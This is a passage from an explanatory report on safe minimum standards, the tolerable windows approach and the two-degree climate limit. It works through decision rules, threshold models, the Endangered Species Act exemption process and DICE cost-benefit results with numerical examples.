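| Insurance: let go | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Lottery: preserve | 10 | 110 | 110 | 10 |
| Lottery: let go | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Regret is how much more society loses than it would have lost if it had known the outcome when choosing. If society preserves a species that turns out to be useless, it loses 10 when it could have lost nothing, so its regret is 10. If it lets a species die out that turns out to be useful, it loses 100 when it could have lost 10, so its regret is 90. These figures are the same in both games, so a rule that minimises the largest regret preserves the species in both.

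The calculation agrees with *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard* (Palmini, 1999), which argued for replacing minimax with minimax regret. One of Palmini's reasons was that minimax violates an axiom from the mathematician John Milnor, under which a gain or loss that arrives whatever one chooses should not affect the choice. In the table, for example, the lottery game is the insurance game with an extra loss of 100 in the "useless" column. Society suffers that loss whether or not it preserves the species, so the loss should not affect its decision, yet adding it reverses the minimax choice.

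Minimax regret protects a species only up to a certain cost. If the disease would cause a loss of 100, preservation must cost less than 50. At a cost of 60, preserving a useless species brings a regret of 60 and losing a useful one brings a regret of 40. Under the rule, society therefore gives up the species, even in the insurance game, where minimax would preserve it. Palmini accepted that the standard is not absolute and depends on how much development society gives up.

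The regret rule has a weakness of its own, because adding an option that it rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose the insurance game also includes a mine that destroys the species, earns 90 if there is no outbreak and loses 200 if there is one. The mine's largest regret is 190, so the rule rejects it. But the mine raises the best result without an outbreak to 90, which raises the largest regret from preserving the species to 100. The largest regret from letting the species go is still 90, so the rule switches from preserving the species to letting it go without building the mine.

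A government that knew the probabilities would not need either rule. If the species has a probability p of proving useful, preserving it reduces the expected loss from disease by 100p, so preservation is worth a cost of 10 whenever p is above 10 per cent. This holds in both games. Supporters of the safe minimum standard reply that nobody knows p, and that assuming equal odds does not help. Bishop and Scott imagine a dam that may cool a river too much for a rare fish to spawn, but may also create new spawning grounds. An analyst who assumes equal odds gives extinction a probability of one-half if the outcomes are survival and extinction, but one-third if survival in the old waters and survival in the new ones count as separate outcomes, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the fish.

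They also cite a 1972 paper in which Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz showed that, under such ignorance, a rational choice can depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. Minimax meets Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions for rational choice, but so does a rule based only on the best outcomes, and minimax leads to abandoning the species in the lottery game. Their result therefore cannot justify the standard by itself.

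The greater difficulty with all these games is that they require the losses to be known, and the safe minimum standard was meant to avoid having to estimate them. If the disease would cost 15 instead of 100, the regret from letting the species go falls to 5, and the minimax regret rule favours letting it go. Economists disagree about such figures. David Simpson and Amy Craft estimated in 1996 that one more species was worth about $33,000 to drug research, and that losing a quarter of all species would cost that research $111 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of projected world output. Bishop and Scott reply that the estimate omits the value of species to farming, energy and the natural systems that support life, and assumes that drugs are close substitutes for one another. In 1999 Craft and Simpson concluded that the value depends on the choice of model.

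### Agreement between moral theories

Alan Randall and Michael Farmer defended the standard on ethical grounds. Bishop and Scott report that Randall and Farmer compared three major schools of ethics and found that all three supported considering a safe minimum standard to protect future generations. Their standard takes biodiversity out of everyday trade-offs, in which giving up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef counts as a gain. Society could still relax the standard, but only after what they called a "serious and searching decision process".

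People can support a safe minimum standard for different ethical reasons, which is a practical advantage in a democracy, where people who disagree about ethics have to agree on policy. But they can still disagree about when to abandon the standard. Someone who cares only about total welfare may give up a species at a much lower cost of preserving it than someone who thinks the present generation has no right to destroy it.

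Scott looked for guidance in the American law of trusts. A trustee manages property for someone else, and the courts expect more caution from trustees than from people investing their own money. A trustee must put keeping the assets safe ahead of making them grow. If the living hold the Earth in trust for later generations, the same duty favours a safe minimum standard, although the analogy doesn't show how much the living should pay.

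### When a standard is the best policy

Margolis and Nævdal (2004) showed in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems* that ordinary welfare economics can sometimes justify a standard. In their model, a pollutant builds up over time and slowly decays. Crossing a certain threshold stock does no harm in itself but makes a catastrophe possible. The hazard rate, which is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet, is zero below the threshold. Above it, the rate is positive and rises with the stock.

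Their condition for stopping at the threshold can be rearranged as

MAC ≤ h(L − K)/(r + δ).

Here MAC is the marginal abatement cost when the stock is held at the threshold, and h is the increase in the hazard rate from each extra tonne. L is the present value of the loss from a catastrophe, and K is the present value of the cost of keeping to the standard for ever. The model subtracts K because abatement stops after a catastrophe, when there is nothing left to protect. The discount rate is r, and δ is the rate at which the pollutant decays.

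Suppose that, in the country from the earlier worked example, 3 per cent of the pollutant decays each year, so that emissions of 40 tonnes a year hold the stock steady at a threshold of 1,333 tonnes. The MAC is still £60, and the annual abatement cost of £1,800 has a present value of £90,000 at a discount rate of 2 per cent. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost £5,000 a year for ever, or £250,000 in present value, and that each tonne above the threshold adds one in 50,000 to the hazard rate. An extra tonne then causes an expected loss of (£250,000 − £90,000)/50,000, or £3.20, in its first year. Dividing by 0.05, the sum of the discount and decay rates, gives a total expected loss of £64. This is more than the £60 it costs to avoid the tonne, so the country should stop at the threshold.

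The calculation still compares marginal cost with marginal damage, but marginal damage now jumps from zero to £64 at the threshold instead of rising smoothly, so the same limit can be right for many different damage estimates. A regulator can be sure that the standard is best knowing only that a catastrophe would cost at least £5,000 a year and that each tonne adds at least one in 50,000 to the hazard rate.

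The result depends on how abruptly the risk begins. If the hazard rate rises so gradually that its slope at the threshold is zero, h is zero and it is always best to accept some risk. Margolis and Nævdal extend their result to an uncertain threshold by measuring the risk from the lowest point at which the threshold might lie. But uncertainty about the location can make the risk begin gradually. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1,333 and 1,433 tonnes, a stock 10 tonnes above the bottom of the range has only a 10 per cent chance of having crossed it. An extra tonne then does about £6 of expected damage, far below the MAC. If a catastrophe would cost £50,000 a year, it is best to stop about 6 tonnes above the bottom of the range. Uncertainty about where a threshold lies therefore supports a strict standard only if the possible loss is very large or the threshold is fairly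 likely to be at the bottom of its range.

### What counts as unacceptably large

Critics argue that Bishop's clause brings back cost-benefit analysis. To call a cost unacceptable, society has to compare it with something, and the obvious comparison is with the harm it would prevent. Seidl and Tisdell report that several economists drew this conclusion and came to treat the standard as a way to flag problems for cost-benefit analysis. Seidl and Tisdell consider the economists' view a misreading, since Bishop said that economics could not decide which costs were unacceptable.

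The clause requires society to set an upper limit on the value of what it is protecting. Suppose abatement in the worked example turns out to be twice as expensive, so the 40-tonne cap has a price of £120, and the government considers any price above £100 unacceptable. It would then loosen the cap to 50 tonnes, where the MAC is £100. By choosing £100, it has judged that the damage avoided by cutting another tonne is not worth more than that. A government that adopted such a clause for catastrophic risk from AI would have to make the same kind of judgement about damage.

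Defenders of the standard reply that it shifts the burden of proof. Under cost-benefit analysis, a project goes ahead if its measured benefits exceed its measured costs by any amount. The standard makes preservation the default, so developers have to show that preservation costs too much. Palmini reached a similar conclusion from minimax regret. Seidl and Tisdell distinguish who has to prove something from how strong the proof must be, in answer to the complaint that nobody can prove an activity harmless. A developer might have to make a convincing case without offering certainty.

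This reply is sound where evidence about damage is missing, because the default then determines the outcome. Suppose that a project is worth £100 million and the measurable benefits of preservation are £90 million, so preservation has a net cost of £10 million. Cost-benefit analysis based on those figures approves the project, while a standard that accepts net costs of up to £30 million rejects it. The two methods disagree whenever the net cost is between zero and £30 million. Someone still has to choose that limit, and if officials choose it separately for each project, after seeing who wants to build what, the standard may give little protection.

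The limit also depends on whose costs count. Ulrich Hampicke, whose work Seidl and Tisdell discuss, asked for whom a cost is unacceptable. A ban on clearing forest may cost a country little but ruin the farmers who live there. Hampicke argued that sharing wealth more fairly would often make the cost acceptable without giving up the standard.

### The US Endangered Species Act

In 1978, the year Bishop published his standard with an escape clause, American law moved from a nearly absolute standard to one that also had an escape clause. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 required federal agencies to make sure that nothing they authorised, funded or carried out was likely to jeopardise a listed species. In June 1978 the Supreme Court ruled in *TVA v. Hill* that Congress meant the Act to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". The Court halted the Tellico Dam, which was more than 80 per cent complete,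 to save a small fish, the snail darter. Less than five months later, according to Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* (2026), Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior officials that can exempt a project from the Act.

The ordinary test for an exemption is a cost-benefit comparison, as Bishop's critics would expect, but it puts the burden of proof on the project. According to Mondaq's *Interior Secretary Convenes Endangered Species Committee (Aka "God Squad")* (2026), the committee must find that there is no reasonable alternative, that the project matters regionally or nationally, and that its benefits "clearly outweigh" those of any course that would conserve the species. The committee must also hold a hearing and, if it grants the exemption, require measures to limit the harm.

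The Act also requires the committee to grant an exemption, without any such comparison, if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Pete Hegseth, who now holds that post under the title Secretary of War, asked the committee to exempt oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico on these grounds, arguing that lawsuits under the Act threatened a reliable supply of fuel. The committee had met only four times before his request, never on national security grounds. It agreed unanimously on 31 March 2026. Nobody had to show that protecting the Gulf's species would cost too much. Environmental groups have sued to block the exemption, as Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act ‘God Squad’ Exempts Offshore Oil And Gas Operations* (2026) reports.

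The Trump administration has also proposed four changes to the rules under the Act. According to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026), they would make it easier to consider economic issues in deciding whether and how to protect a species. Cost is a reason to abandon a standard that already applies under Bishop's clause, but the proposed rules could also make it a reason not to protect a species in the first place.

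## The tolerable windows approach and the two-degree limit

A safe minimum standard protects one resource from one kind of loss. Climate policy has to guard against more than one, because cutting emissions too slowly risks harmful warming and cutting them too fast risks damaging the economy. In the mid-1990s German scientists developed the tolerable windows approach to handle several limits together. For each climate or economic outcome they consider intolerable, analysts set a guardrail, a limit that policy must not cross. They then work backwards to find every emissions path that stays within all the guardrails. The first use of this method produced the most detailed early argument for limiting warming to two degrees.

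### Working backwards from the limits

When Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues published *The Tolerable Windows Approach* in 1999, most climate studies assumed a rate of economic growth, projected the emissions and then calculated the warming. The paper objected that researchers working this way could try many scenarios without finding one that all governments would accept. An inverse calculation avoids this problem by starting from acceptable outcomes.

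Suppose that a country emitted 100 tonnes in the past decade. Its scientists advise emitting a total of no more than 120 tonnes over the next two decades. Its economists advise that cutting emissions by more than half from one decade to the next would cause serious disruption. The table shows what these two guardrails allow.

| Emissions in first decade | Lowest feasible in second decade | Highest allowed in second decade |
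|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 70 |
| 65 | 32.5 | 55 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 90 | 45 | 30 |

The country can emit between 50 and 80 tonnes in the first decade, but the more it emits then, the less choice it has later. At 80 tonnes it has only one path left, and at 90 it has none, because it would have to cut emissions faster than its economy could bear.

A cost-benefit analysis would give a single path, perhaps 65 tonnes followed by 45, and a new estimate of the damage would change it. The inverse calculation gives all the permitted paths and leaves the choice to negotiators, or to a further criterion such as lowest cost. It can also show that the guardrails conflict. If the scientists' limit were 70 tonnes instead of 120, no path would satisfy both guardrails, because even halving emissions twice produces 75 tonnes in total. The country would then have to relax one of them. A cost-benefit analysis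 without fixed limits always yields a best path, even if people would consider it intolerable.

Petschel-Held and colleagues expressed no preference between the two approaches. But they noted that to choose a single best path, governments must first agree on how to weigh species, human lives and future generations against money, which they considered unrealistic. They also acknowledged that a rigid limit fits ordinary cost-benefit reasoning only if damage rises extremely steeply at the boundary, much as it does at the threshold in Margolis and Nævdal's model. Since nobody could reliably locate such boundaries in the climate, they turned to Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, in which people look for an option that is good enough. They pointed out that governments had negotiated the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer this way, agreeing on acceptable limits without a detailed comparison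 of costs and benefits.

A set of permitted paths does not determine a single price, so to derive a target-consistent price, a government still has to choose one path, usually the cheapest, and find the marginal abatement cost along it.

### How the German council derived its window

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) advises the German government. It first used the inverse method in *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a statement for the United Nations climate conference in Berlin. The council started from two principles, preserving Creation and avoiding unreasonable costs.

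The council turned the first principle into a range of temperatures. Present-day ecosystems took shape during the late Quaternary, when ice ages alternated with warm periods. The council put the lowest global average temperature of that period at 10.4 degrees, in the last ice age, and the highest at 16.1 degrees, in the warm period before it. It added half a degree at each end, which gave a window from 9.9 to 16.6 degrees. The average in 1995 was 15.3 degrees, which left room for 1.3 degrees of further warming. Petschel-Held and colleagues put the pre-industrial temperature at 14.6 degrees, so the top of the window is 2 degrees above it.

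The second principle led to a limit on the speed of warming. According to the council, economists expected serious social disruption if climate costs stayed at 3–5 per cent of world output for decades. It took 5 per cent as the most the world could bear, and noted that West Germany was transferring about that share of its national output to the East each year. Most studies estimated that a doubling of CO2, with warming of about 0.2 degrees a decade, would cost only 1–2 per cent of world output. But these studies left out extreme weather and interactions with other environmental problems, such as soil degradation. The council set its limit at 0.2 degrees a decade because it judged that, with these effects included, warming at that rate could cost as much as 5 per cent.

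The council called its assumptions about damage an educated guess. It also gave a separate ecological argument for the same limit of 0.2 degrees a decade. Ecosystems probably struggle to adapt to warming of more than 0.1 degrees a decade, and the council allowed twice that. The limit on the rate of warming therefore did not depend entirely on damage estimates. But the council used them even though it had chosen a method meant to need few of them.

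Because ecosystems and societies would find it harder to adapt near the top of the window, the council lowered the permitted rate there. In the last degree below the limit, the maximum rate in degrees per decade is

0.2 × √(16.6 − T),

where T is the global average temperature. The world may warm by 0.2 degrees a decade at 15.6 degrees, by 0.1 at 16.35, and not at all at 16.6.

WBGU then compared two ways of staying inside the window, starting from emissions of about 7.6 billion tonnes of carbon (GtC) a year. If emissions kept growing on trend, the world would reach the edge of the window in less than 30 years and would then have to cut emissions by about 40 per cent within a few years. It could avoid that sudden cut by turning the trend around in about five years and reducing emissions by just under 1 per cent a year until 2155. The delayed path allowed 820 GtC over 200 years and the steady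 one 802 GtC. Delay would therefore allow only about 2 per cent more emissions and would require a cut that the council thought the economy could not manage.

### How much carbon the window allowed

The 1999 paper gives the equations behind such figures, so it is possible to follow the calculation backwards from two degrees. In the paper's model, warming settles at W degrees above the pre-industrial level if the concentration of CO2, in parts per million (ppm), settles at

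C = 290 × e^(0.1954W).

For two degrees, C is 429 ppm, which is 139 ppm above the model's pre-industrial level of 290 ppm. In this model the oceans eventually absorb about 85 per cent of all emissions, so each extra ppm that remains corresponds to about 14.2 GtC emitted. Total emissions can therefore reach about 1,975 GtC. People had emitted 426 GtC by 1995, which left about 1,550 GtC.

The limit on the speed of warming allowed the world to use only part of this total in the near future. Petschel-Held and colleagues first calculated the most that people could emit without leaving the window, which was 475 GtC by 2050 and 640 GtC by 2100. To reach these totals, the world would have to emit 125 GtC almost at once, nearly 16 years' worth at the rate of the time, because the quickest way to use up the allowance is to go straight to the edge of the window and stay there. The guardrails allowed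 this policy, although nobody would propose it.

They therefore added a requirement that emissions change smoothly. This reduced the permitted totals to 370 GtC by 2050 and 585 GtC by 2100, or about 1,360 and 2,150 billion tonnes of CO2, since a tonne of carbon forms 3.67 tonnes of CO2. They also tested a tighter limit of 0.1 degrees a decade and found that no path could meet it if the world could not cut emissions by more than 2 per cent a year.

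These figures are of historical interest only. They count emissions from 1995, and even if emissions had stayed at the model's 1995 level of 7.9 GtC a year, the world would have used about 245 of the 370 GtC by 2026. The smooth path also required emissions to start falling by about 2003, but they kept rising. If cuts could not exceed 2 per cent a year, emissions could grow for at most 15 years, until 2010. They kept growing after that date too, so on the paper's assumptions there is probably no permitted path left.

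The model was simple and covered only CO2, and Petschel-Held and colleagues called all their numerical results provisional. The figure of 1,550 GtC also depends on the oceans having centuries to absorb most of the carbon. Modern carbon budgets are far smaller and are based on a different relationship between emissions and warming.

### From Nordhaus to the Paris Agreement

William Nordhaus made a similar argument from past temperatures in 1975, twenty years before the German council. According to *Targets in International Climate Policy* (Otto and Held 2022), he wrote that warming of more than 2 or 3 degrees would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. He measured warming from the temperature at the time, which was already above the pre-industrial level. In his calculations, he limited the CO2 concentration to twice its original level, and he called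 his method of setting this limit "deeply unsatisfactory". He later became the best-known advocate of applying cost-benefit analysis to the climate.

In *2°C*, Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011) concluded that the two-degree limit has no clear origin. Participants at a conference in Bellagio, Italy, proposed it in 1987, and in 1991 the researchers Vellinga and Swart made it the danger threshold in a scheme modelled on traffic lights. Also in 1987, members of the German physical and meteorological societies called for a limit of 1.5 degrees, arguing that the global temperature had varied by no more than 1.5–2 degrees since the last ice age.

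In 1996, the Council of the European Union adopted a limit of two degrees of warming above the pre-industrial level. It added that concentrations below 550 ppm of CO2 should guide efforts to limit emissions, but 550 ppm was too high to meet the temperature limit. The IPCC's 2001 report equated two degrees with roughly 450 ppm of CO2, and in the 1999 model a steady 550 ppm eventually leads to about 3.3 degrees.

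The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 contained no temperature limit. Its caps on industrialised countries' emissions came out of political bargaining, and negotiators knew these were too weak to stabilise the climate. The European Union revived its proposal for a two-degree limit in 2005, as governments began to discuss what should follow Kyoto.

In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments recognised "the scientific view that the increase in global temperature should be below 2°C". Cointe and colleagues object that scientists had never clearly recommended this limit. The IPCC, which avoids telling governments what to do, had described the figure as a European Union proposal. Negotiators had also discussed limits on concentrations and on emissions, but could agree only on a temperature limit, which was the easiest to understand and the least binding.

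The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty, unlike the Copenhagen Accord, which was a political agreement. Its parties aim to hold warming "well below" two degrees and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 degrees. They included the lower figure under pressure from small island states, which had called two degrees inadequate during earlier talks. The parties also aim to balance emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in the second half of this century.

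The lower figure, 1.5 degrees, has since gained legal weight. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated it as the parties' agreed primary temperature goal. The world is already close to that level. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55 degrees warmer than the late nineteenth century. A single year above 1.5 degrees does not breach the goal, which refers to warming averaged over a longer period.

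### The charge that two degrees is arbitrary

The American political scientist Pielke, in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, traces the limit directly to the German council and argues that it no longer has a scientific basis. The council took its temperature range from a 1987 study. The IPCC's 2021 report put the warm period before the last ice age at only 0.5–1.5 degrees above the pre-industrial level. Pielke adds the council's half-degree margin to the lower figure and concludes that the council's method should now give a limit of one degree, which the world has already passed.

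His result depends on taking the low end of the range, since the midpoint gives 1.5 degrees and the high end gives two. The council's own figure for the warm period was 1.5 degrees above the pre-industrial level, which is still within the IPCC's range. The high end also fits the council's purpose better, because the council wanted the window to extend to the highest temperature of the period. The new evidence therefore shows that the method cannot distinguish between a limit of one degree and a limit of two, not that the limit should be one degree.

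The margin is harder to defend. Otto and Held note that the council never justified its choice of half a degree. The council's figures would have given a limit of 1.5 degrees with no margin and 2.5 degrees with a margin of one degree. Even a precise record of past temperatures would justify caution only by showing that a warmer world is unfamiliar, and it would not measure how much harm the warming would do.

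Pielke's criticism applies to one derivation of the limit, however, and Cointe and colleagues found that others had proposed the same limit earlier and for different reasons. Carlo Jaeger and Julia Jaeger, whose 2011 review Otto and Held discuss, sorted the arguments for it into three groups. The first holds that catastrophe becomes likely beyond two degrees, and the second that costs and benefits balance there. The Jaegers found no consensus on where catastrophe begins and considered the cost-benefit claim controversial. They preferred the third, which treats two degrees as a focal point, a value on which many parties can coordinate because each expects the others to use it.

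A voting age of 18 is a similar convention. Nobody's judgement changes on their eighteenth birthday, but the law needs a single age, and there are good reasons to reject both 8 and 40. A government can likewise have good reasons to prefer a limit of two degrees to one of five without claiming that anything special happens at two. Brigitte Knopf and colleagues also defended the limit as a focal point, and they did not distinguish between 1.9 and 2.1 degrees.

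Coordination alone cannot justify the two-degree limit, because it would support 1.5 or 2.5 degrees equally well if governments had agreed on either. Some judgement about harm has to narrow the range first. Otto and Held base that judgement on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat does not justify inaction. A cost-benefit analysis requires estimates of every step from emissions to economic loss, whereas a precautionary limit can be based on the last step that scientists understand well enough.

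They compare limiting warming with limiting sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. European governments first agreed to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent, before they fully understood the effects. Researchers then worked out critical loads, the levels of pollution below which an ecosystem is assumed to suffer no harm, and governments based later targets on them. A two-degree limit could likewise serve until scientists better understand the effects of warming. But research may not produce a similar threshold for the climate as a whole, because warming causes many kinds of harm that begin at different temperatures.

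Other critics object that no one can tell from the limit what they have to do. In interviews with Otto and Held, the policy researchers Oliver Geden and Niklas Höhne said they would prefer a target of zero emissions, which every country and company can apply to itself. Pielke favours a similar target, the end of fossil fuel use. Such a target is clearer, but it still needs a date. A country that cuts its emissions from 100 tonnes a year to zero in a straight line emits 1,250 tonnes if it takes 25 years and 2,500 if it takes 50. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who helped to develop the tolerable windows approach, therefore argued that a zero target has to be derived from a temperature limit, because otherwise its date would be arbitrary.

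A focal point also has to be stable to be useful. Nobody could plan around a limit that governments revised after every new study of past temperatures, but if they never revised it, they could end up defending a number after the reasons for it had disappeared. The Paris Agreement shows that governments can add a stricter goal while keeping the old one, though they then have two numbers.

This matters for pricing because the MAC depends on the exact limit. In the country from the first worked example, the price is £60 with a limit of 40 tonnes and £50 with a limit of 50 tonnes. If the reasons for caution support both limits equally well, the £10 difference comes from convention alone.

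## Testing the two-degree limit with cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis can help check a limit that may have been chosen partly by convention, because economists can use it to calculate the best level of warming without assuming a limit. The 2016 version of Nordhaus's DICE model, the best-known tool for this, put that level at 3.5 degrees. Other researchers have since changed the model's assumptions and obtained results close to two degrees.

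### How DICE finds an optimal temperature

DICE treats the world as a single economy that divides its income between consumption, investment and cutting emissions. In each five-year step, the output that remains after climate costs is

(1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) × gross output,

where Ω is the share of output lost to climate damage and Λ is the share spent on abatement. The working-paper version of *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which introduced DICE-2023, sets

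Ω = 0.003467 × T² and Λ = θ × μ^2.6.

T is warming since 1765, and damage is 3.1 per cent of output when T is 3 degrees. The share of emissions cut is μ, and θ is the cost of cutting all of them, which starts at 11 per cent of output and falls to 2.7 per cent by 2100. The cost of cutting emissions rises with μ to the power of 2.6, so halving them costs about a sixth as much as ending them.

A computer then searches for the path of saving and abatement with the highest total discounted welfare. The MAC equals the SCC along this path, and the resulting warming is the optimal temperature. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* points out that the solution assumes perfect foresight about damage and abatement costs. Modellers can also impose a temperature limit and use DICE to find the cheapest way to meet it.

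As a simplified example, suppose that the world will warm by 4 degrees without any policy. In present value, damage costs 0.25 per cent of income times the square of the warming, and abatement costs 0.5 per cent of income times the square of the warming avoided. With no policy, damage costs 4 per cent of income. The total cost is lowest at about 2.7 degrees, where damage and abatement together cost 2.7 per cent. At 2 degrees they cost 3 per cent. A two-degree limit therefore passes a cost-benefit test if the test compares it with no policy, but not if the test requires the lowest total cost.

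DICE-2023 gives a similar result. Compared with current policies, its optimal path raises the present value of world consumption by $119.7 trillion, and a two-degree limit raises it by $107.3 trillion. The limit achieves about 90 per cent of the optimal path's gain, and the shortfall is less than 0.2 per cent of the total value of consumption. In the model, moving from current policies to either path therefore raises consumption far more than moving from the limit to the optimal path.

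### From 3.5 degrees to 2.6

Nordhaus has revised DICE many times. In *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (Nordhaus, 2018), he compared the first version, from 1992, with the one he used in 2017. Between the two, his projection of world output in 2100 grew by a factor of 3.5, his SCC for 2015 rose from $5 to $31 a tonne, and projected warming by 2100 on the baseline path rose from 3.2 to 4.3 degrees.

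DICE-2023 lowered that baseline to 3.6 degrees and the optimum to 2.6. It raised estimated damage at 3 degrees from 2.1 to 3.1 per cent of output, used a new model of the carbon cycle and allowed the world to cut greenhouse gases other than industrial CO2. A limit of 1.5 degrees was infeasible within the model's constraints because emissions would have had to fall almost to zero in five years.

### Which assumptions lower the optimum

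Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, changed DICE-2016 step by step. They ran each version with Nordhaus's discounting and with the views of 173 experts on discounting. The "median path" is the median temperature across separate runs for each expert. The "median view" is the result of a single run using the experts' median answer for each discounting parameter. The table shows the optimal warming in 2100, in degrees, as the changes accumulate.

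| Version of the model | Nordhaus's discounting | Median path | Median view |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| With new climate model and higher damage | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| With lower emissions of other gases | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| With early negative emissions and a limit on the speed of cuts | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Under Nordhaus's discounting, the new climate model lowered the optimum by 0.5 degrees, to just under 3, and higher damage estimates lowered it by another 0.7. Hänsel and colleagues took their damage function from Howard and Sterner, whose preferred estimate is a loss of 6.7 per cent of output at 3 degrees. Higher damage estimates therefore contributed most to bringing the optimum down to two degrees without a change in discounting.

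**Discounting.** Across the full range of expert opinion, discounting had the largest effect. In the Ramsey formula, Nordhaus's values give a discount rate of 4.4 per cent if consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, and the median expert's values give 2.5 per cent. Changing to the median view lowered optimal warming by a full degree in the original DICE-2016, but by only half a degree after the climate and damage changes. Because the effect of each assumption depends on the others, none accounts for a fixed share of the result.

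Hänsel and colleagues found that 76 per cent of the experts' discounting choices led to an optimum below 2 degrees, and 32 per cent to one below 1.5. These shares reflect disagreement about discounting, with every other assumption in the updated model held fixed, and are not probabilities that the targets are right.

DICE-2023 sets its discount rate differently, starting from a risk-free return of 2 per cent and adding half of a 5 per cent risk premium, which gives 4.5 per cent in the near term and less later. The premium is included because an investment is less valuable if it pays off mainly when people are already rich. The share of one-half, called the climate beta, reflects a judgement that returns on abatement partly follow the wider economy. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* acknowledges that the evidence for this figure is thin. The figure matters because the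 two-degree limit passes the model's cost-benefit test at a constant rate of 2 per cent, the near-term rate that a climate beta of zero would give.

The larger a pulse of CO2, the larger the share of it that stays in the air. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* cites a comparison of detailed models in which 30 per cent of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon remained after a century, compared with 70 per cent of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. Nordhaus had fitted the carbon cycle in DICE-2016 to very high total emissions, so the model overstated how much carbon would remain if the world emitted little, and it made low temperatures look harder to reach than they were. Correcting this lowered both the optimal temperature and the social cost of carbon, because each tonne then did less harm. A lower optimal temperature therefore doesn't always mean a higher carbon price.

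**Abatement costs.** DICE-2023 assumes replacing the last fossil fuels will cost $515 a tonne of CO2 in 2050, which is high compared with some estimates for renewable energy or carbon capture. But it also assumes every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, which makes abatement cheaper than it is likely to be. These assumptions move the optimum in opposite directions, and it is not clear which has the larger effect.

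DICE-2016 took emissions of greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide as given. Hänsel and colleagues replaced them with a lower path from a scenario that already included strong climate policy, which lowered the optimum from 2.2 to 2.0 degrees under Nordhaus's discounting. This drop is weak evidence for the two-degree limit, because the model did not count the cost of the extra cuts and the scenario was itself built around a strict climate target. DICE-2023 includes the cost of cutting these gases.

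**Negative emissions.** Nordhaus's 2016 version did not let the world remove more CO2 than it emitted until after 2160. Hänsel and colleagues allowed this from 2050. The change lowered optimal warming by less than 0.1 degrees and mainly postponed emission cuts, shifting more of their cost to later generations.

### Damage to economic growth

Most versions of DICE treat damage as a loss of output in the year it occurs. Glanemann, Willner and Levermann (2020), in *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, instead used work by Marshall Burke and colleagues on how temperature affects economic growth. From national data for 1960–2010, Burke's group estimated that a country's annual growth varies with its average temperature T according to

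0.0127T − 0.0005T².

Economic growth is highest at an average temperature of about 13 degrees. In a world that averages about 15 degrees, one more degree lowers growth by roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year. After 80 years, this would leave income nearly a fifth lower.

DICE needs a function for damage to output, so Glanemann and colleagues searched for one that would reproduce these growth losses in a world without climate policy. With this function in DICE-2013, the optimal warming was about 2 degrees. When they repeated the calculation 1,000 times with resampled data, the median optimum was 2.1 degrees and the likely range was 1.8 to 3 degrees, and 40 per cent of the runs gave a value below 2 degrees.

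They explain the clustering around two degrees by the shape of the abatement cost curve. Without negative emissions, the cost of stopping warming rises indefinitely as the target approaches the present temperature, so even much higher damage lowers the optimal temperature only a little. In the simplified model, doubling the damage coefficient from 0.5 to 1 lowers the optimum from 2 degrees to 1.3. If the abatement cost instead rises in proportion to 1/(T − 1.2), and the optimum again starts at 2 degrees, the same doubling lowers it only to 1.8.

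The same reasoning explains why the optimum rose to 2.4 degrees when climate sensitivity was set at 4 degrees instead of 2.9, even though each tonne of CO2 then does more harm. A low temperature is more expensive to reach in a more sensitive climate, and this added cost outweighed the extra damage.

According to the abstract, the Paris Agreement is optimal whatever one assumes about inequality and time preference, but the paper's other tests are less favourable. Some used earlier estimates by Melissa Dell and colleagues of the link between temperature and growth, based on a similar dataset. Changing only the statistical specification of these estimates moved the optimum between 1.7 and 4 degrees, though most results lay between 1.7 and 2.3. The optimum was highest when the estimates implied that rich countries benefit from warming, in which case it was best to have no climate policy.

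The method also makes stabilisation look more attractive than the original growth estimates imply. If warming slows growth, then each year the world stays warm, income falls further behind what it would have been without warming. But the converted damage function assigns one fixed loss to each temperature, so income stops falling further behind once warming stabilises at 2 degrees.

Newer estimates of damage are larger still. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), a working paper, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig related economic output to global average temperature instead of each country's own. They estimated that one degree of warming reduces world output by 12 per cent, which implied an SCC of over $1,000 a tonne. Global temperature may capture storms and other extremes that national averages miss. But there is only one global temperature record, so the estimate depends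 on a few decades of data in which many other things affected the world economy. Damage on this scale would make a two-degree limit easy to justify.

*The Economic Commitment of Climate Change* (2024), by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, should not be used as evidence here. It projected that past emissions had committed the world to a 19 per cent loss of income by mid-century. *Nature* retracted it in December 2025, after critics showed that faulty data for Uzbekistan had strongly influenced the results. The optima of Hänsel's and Glanemann's groups and of DICE-2023 do not depend on it.

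### Tipping points

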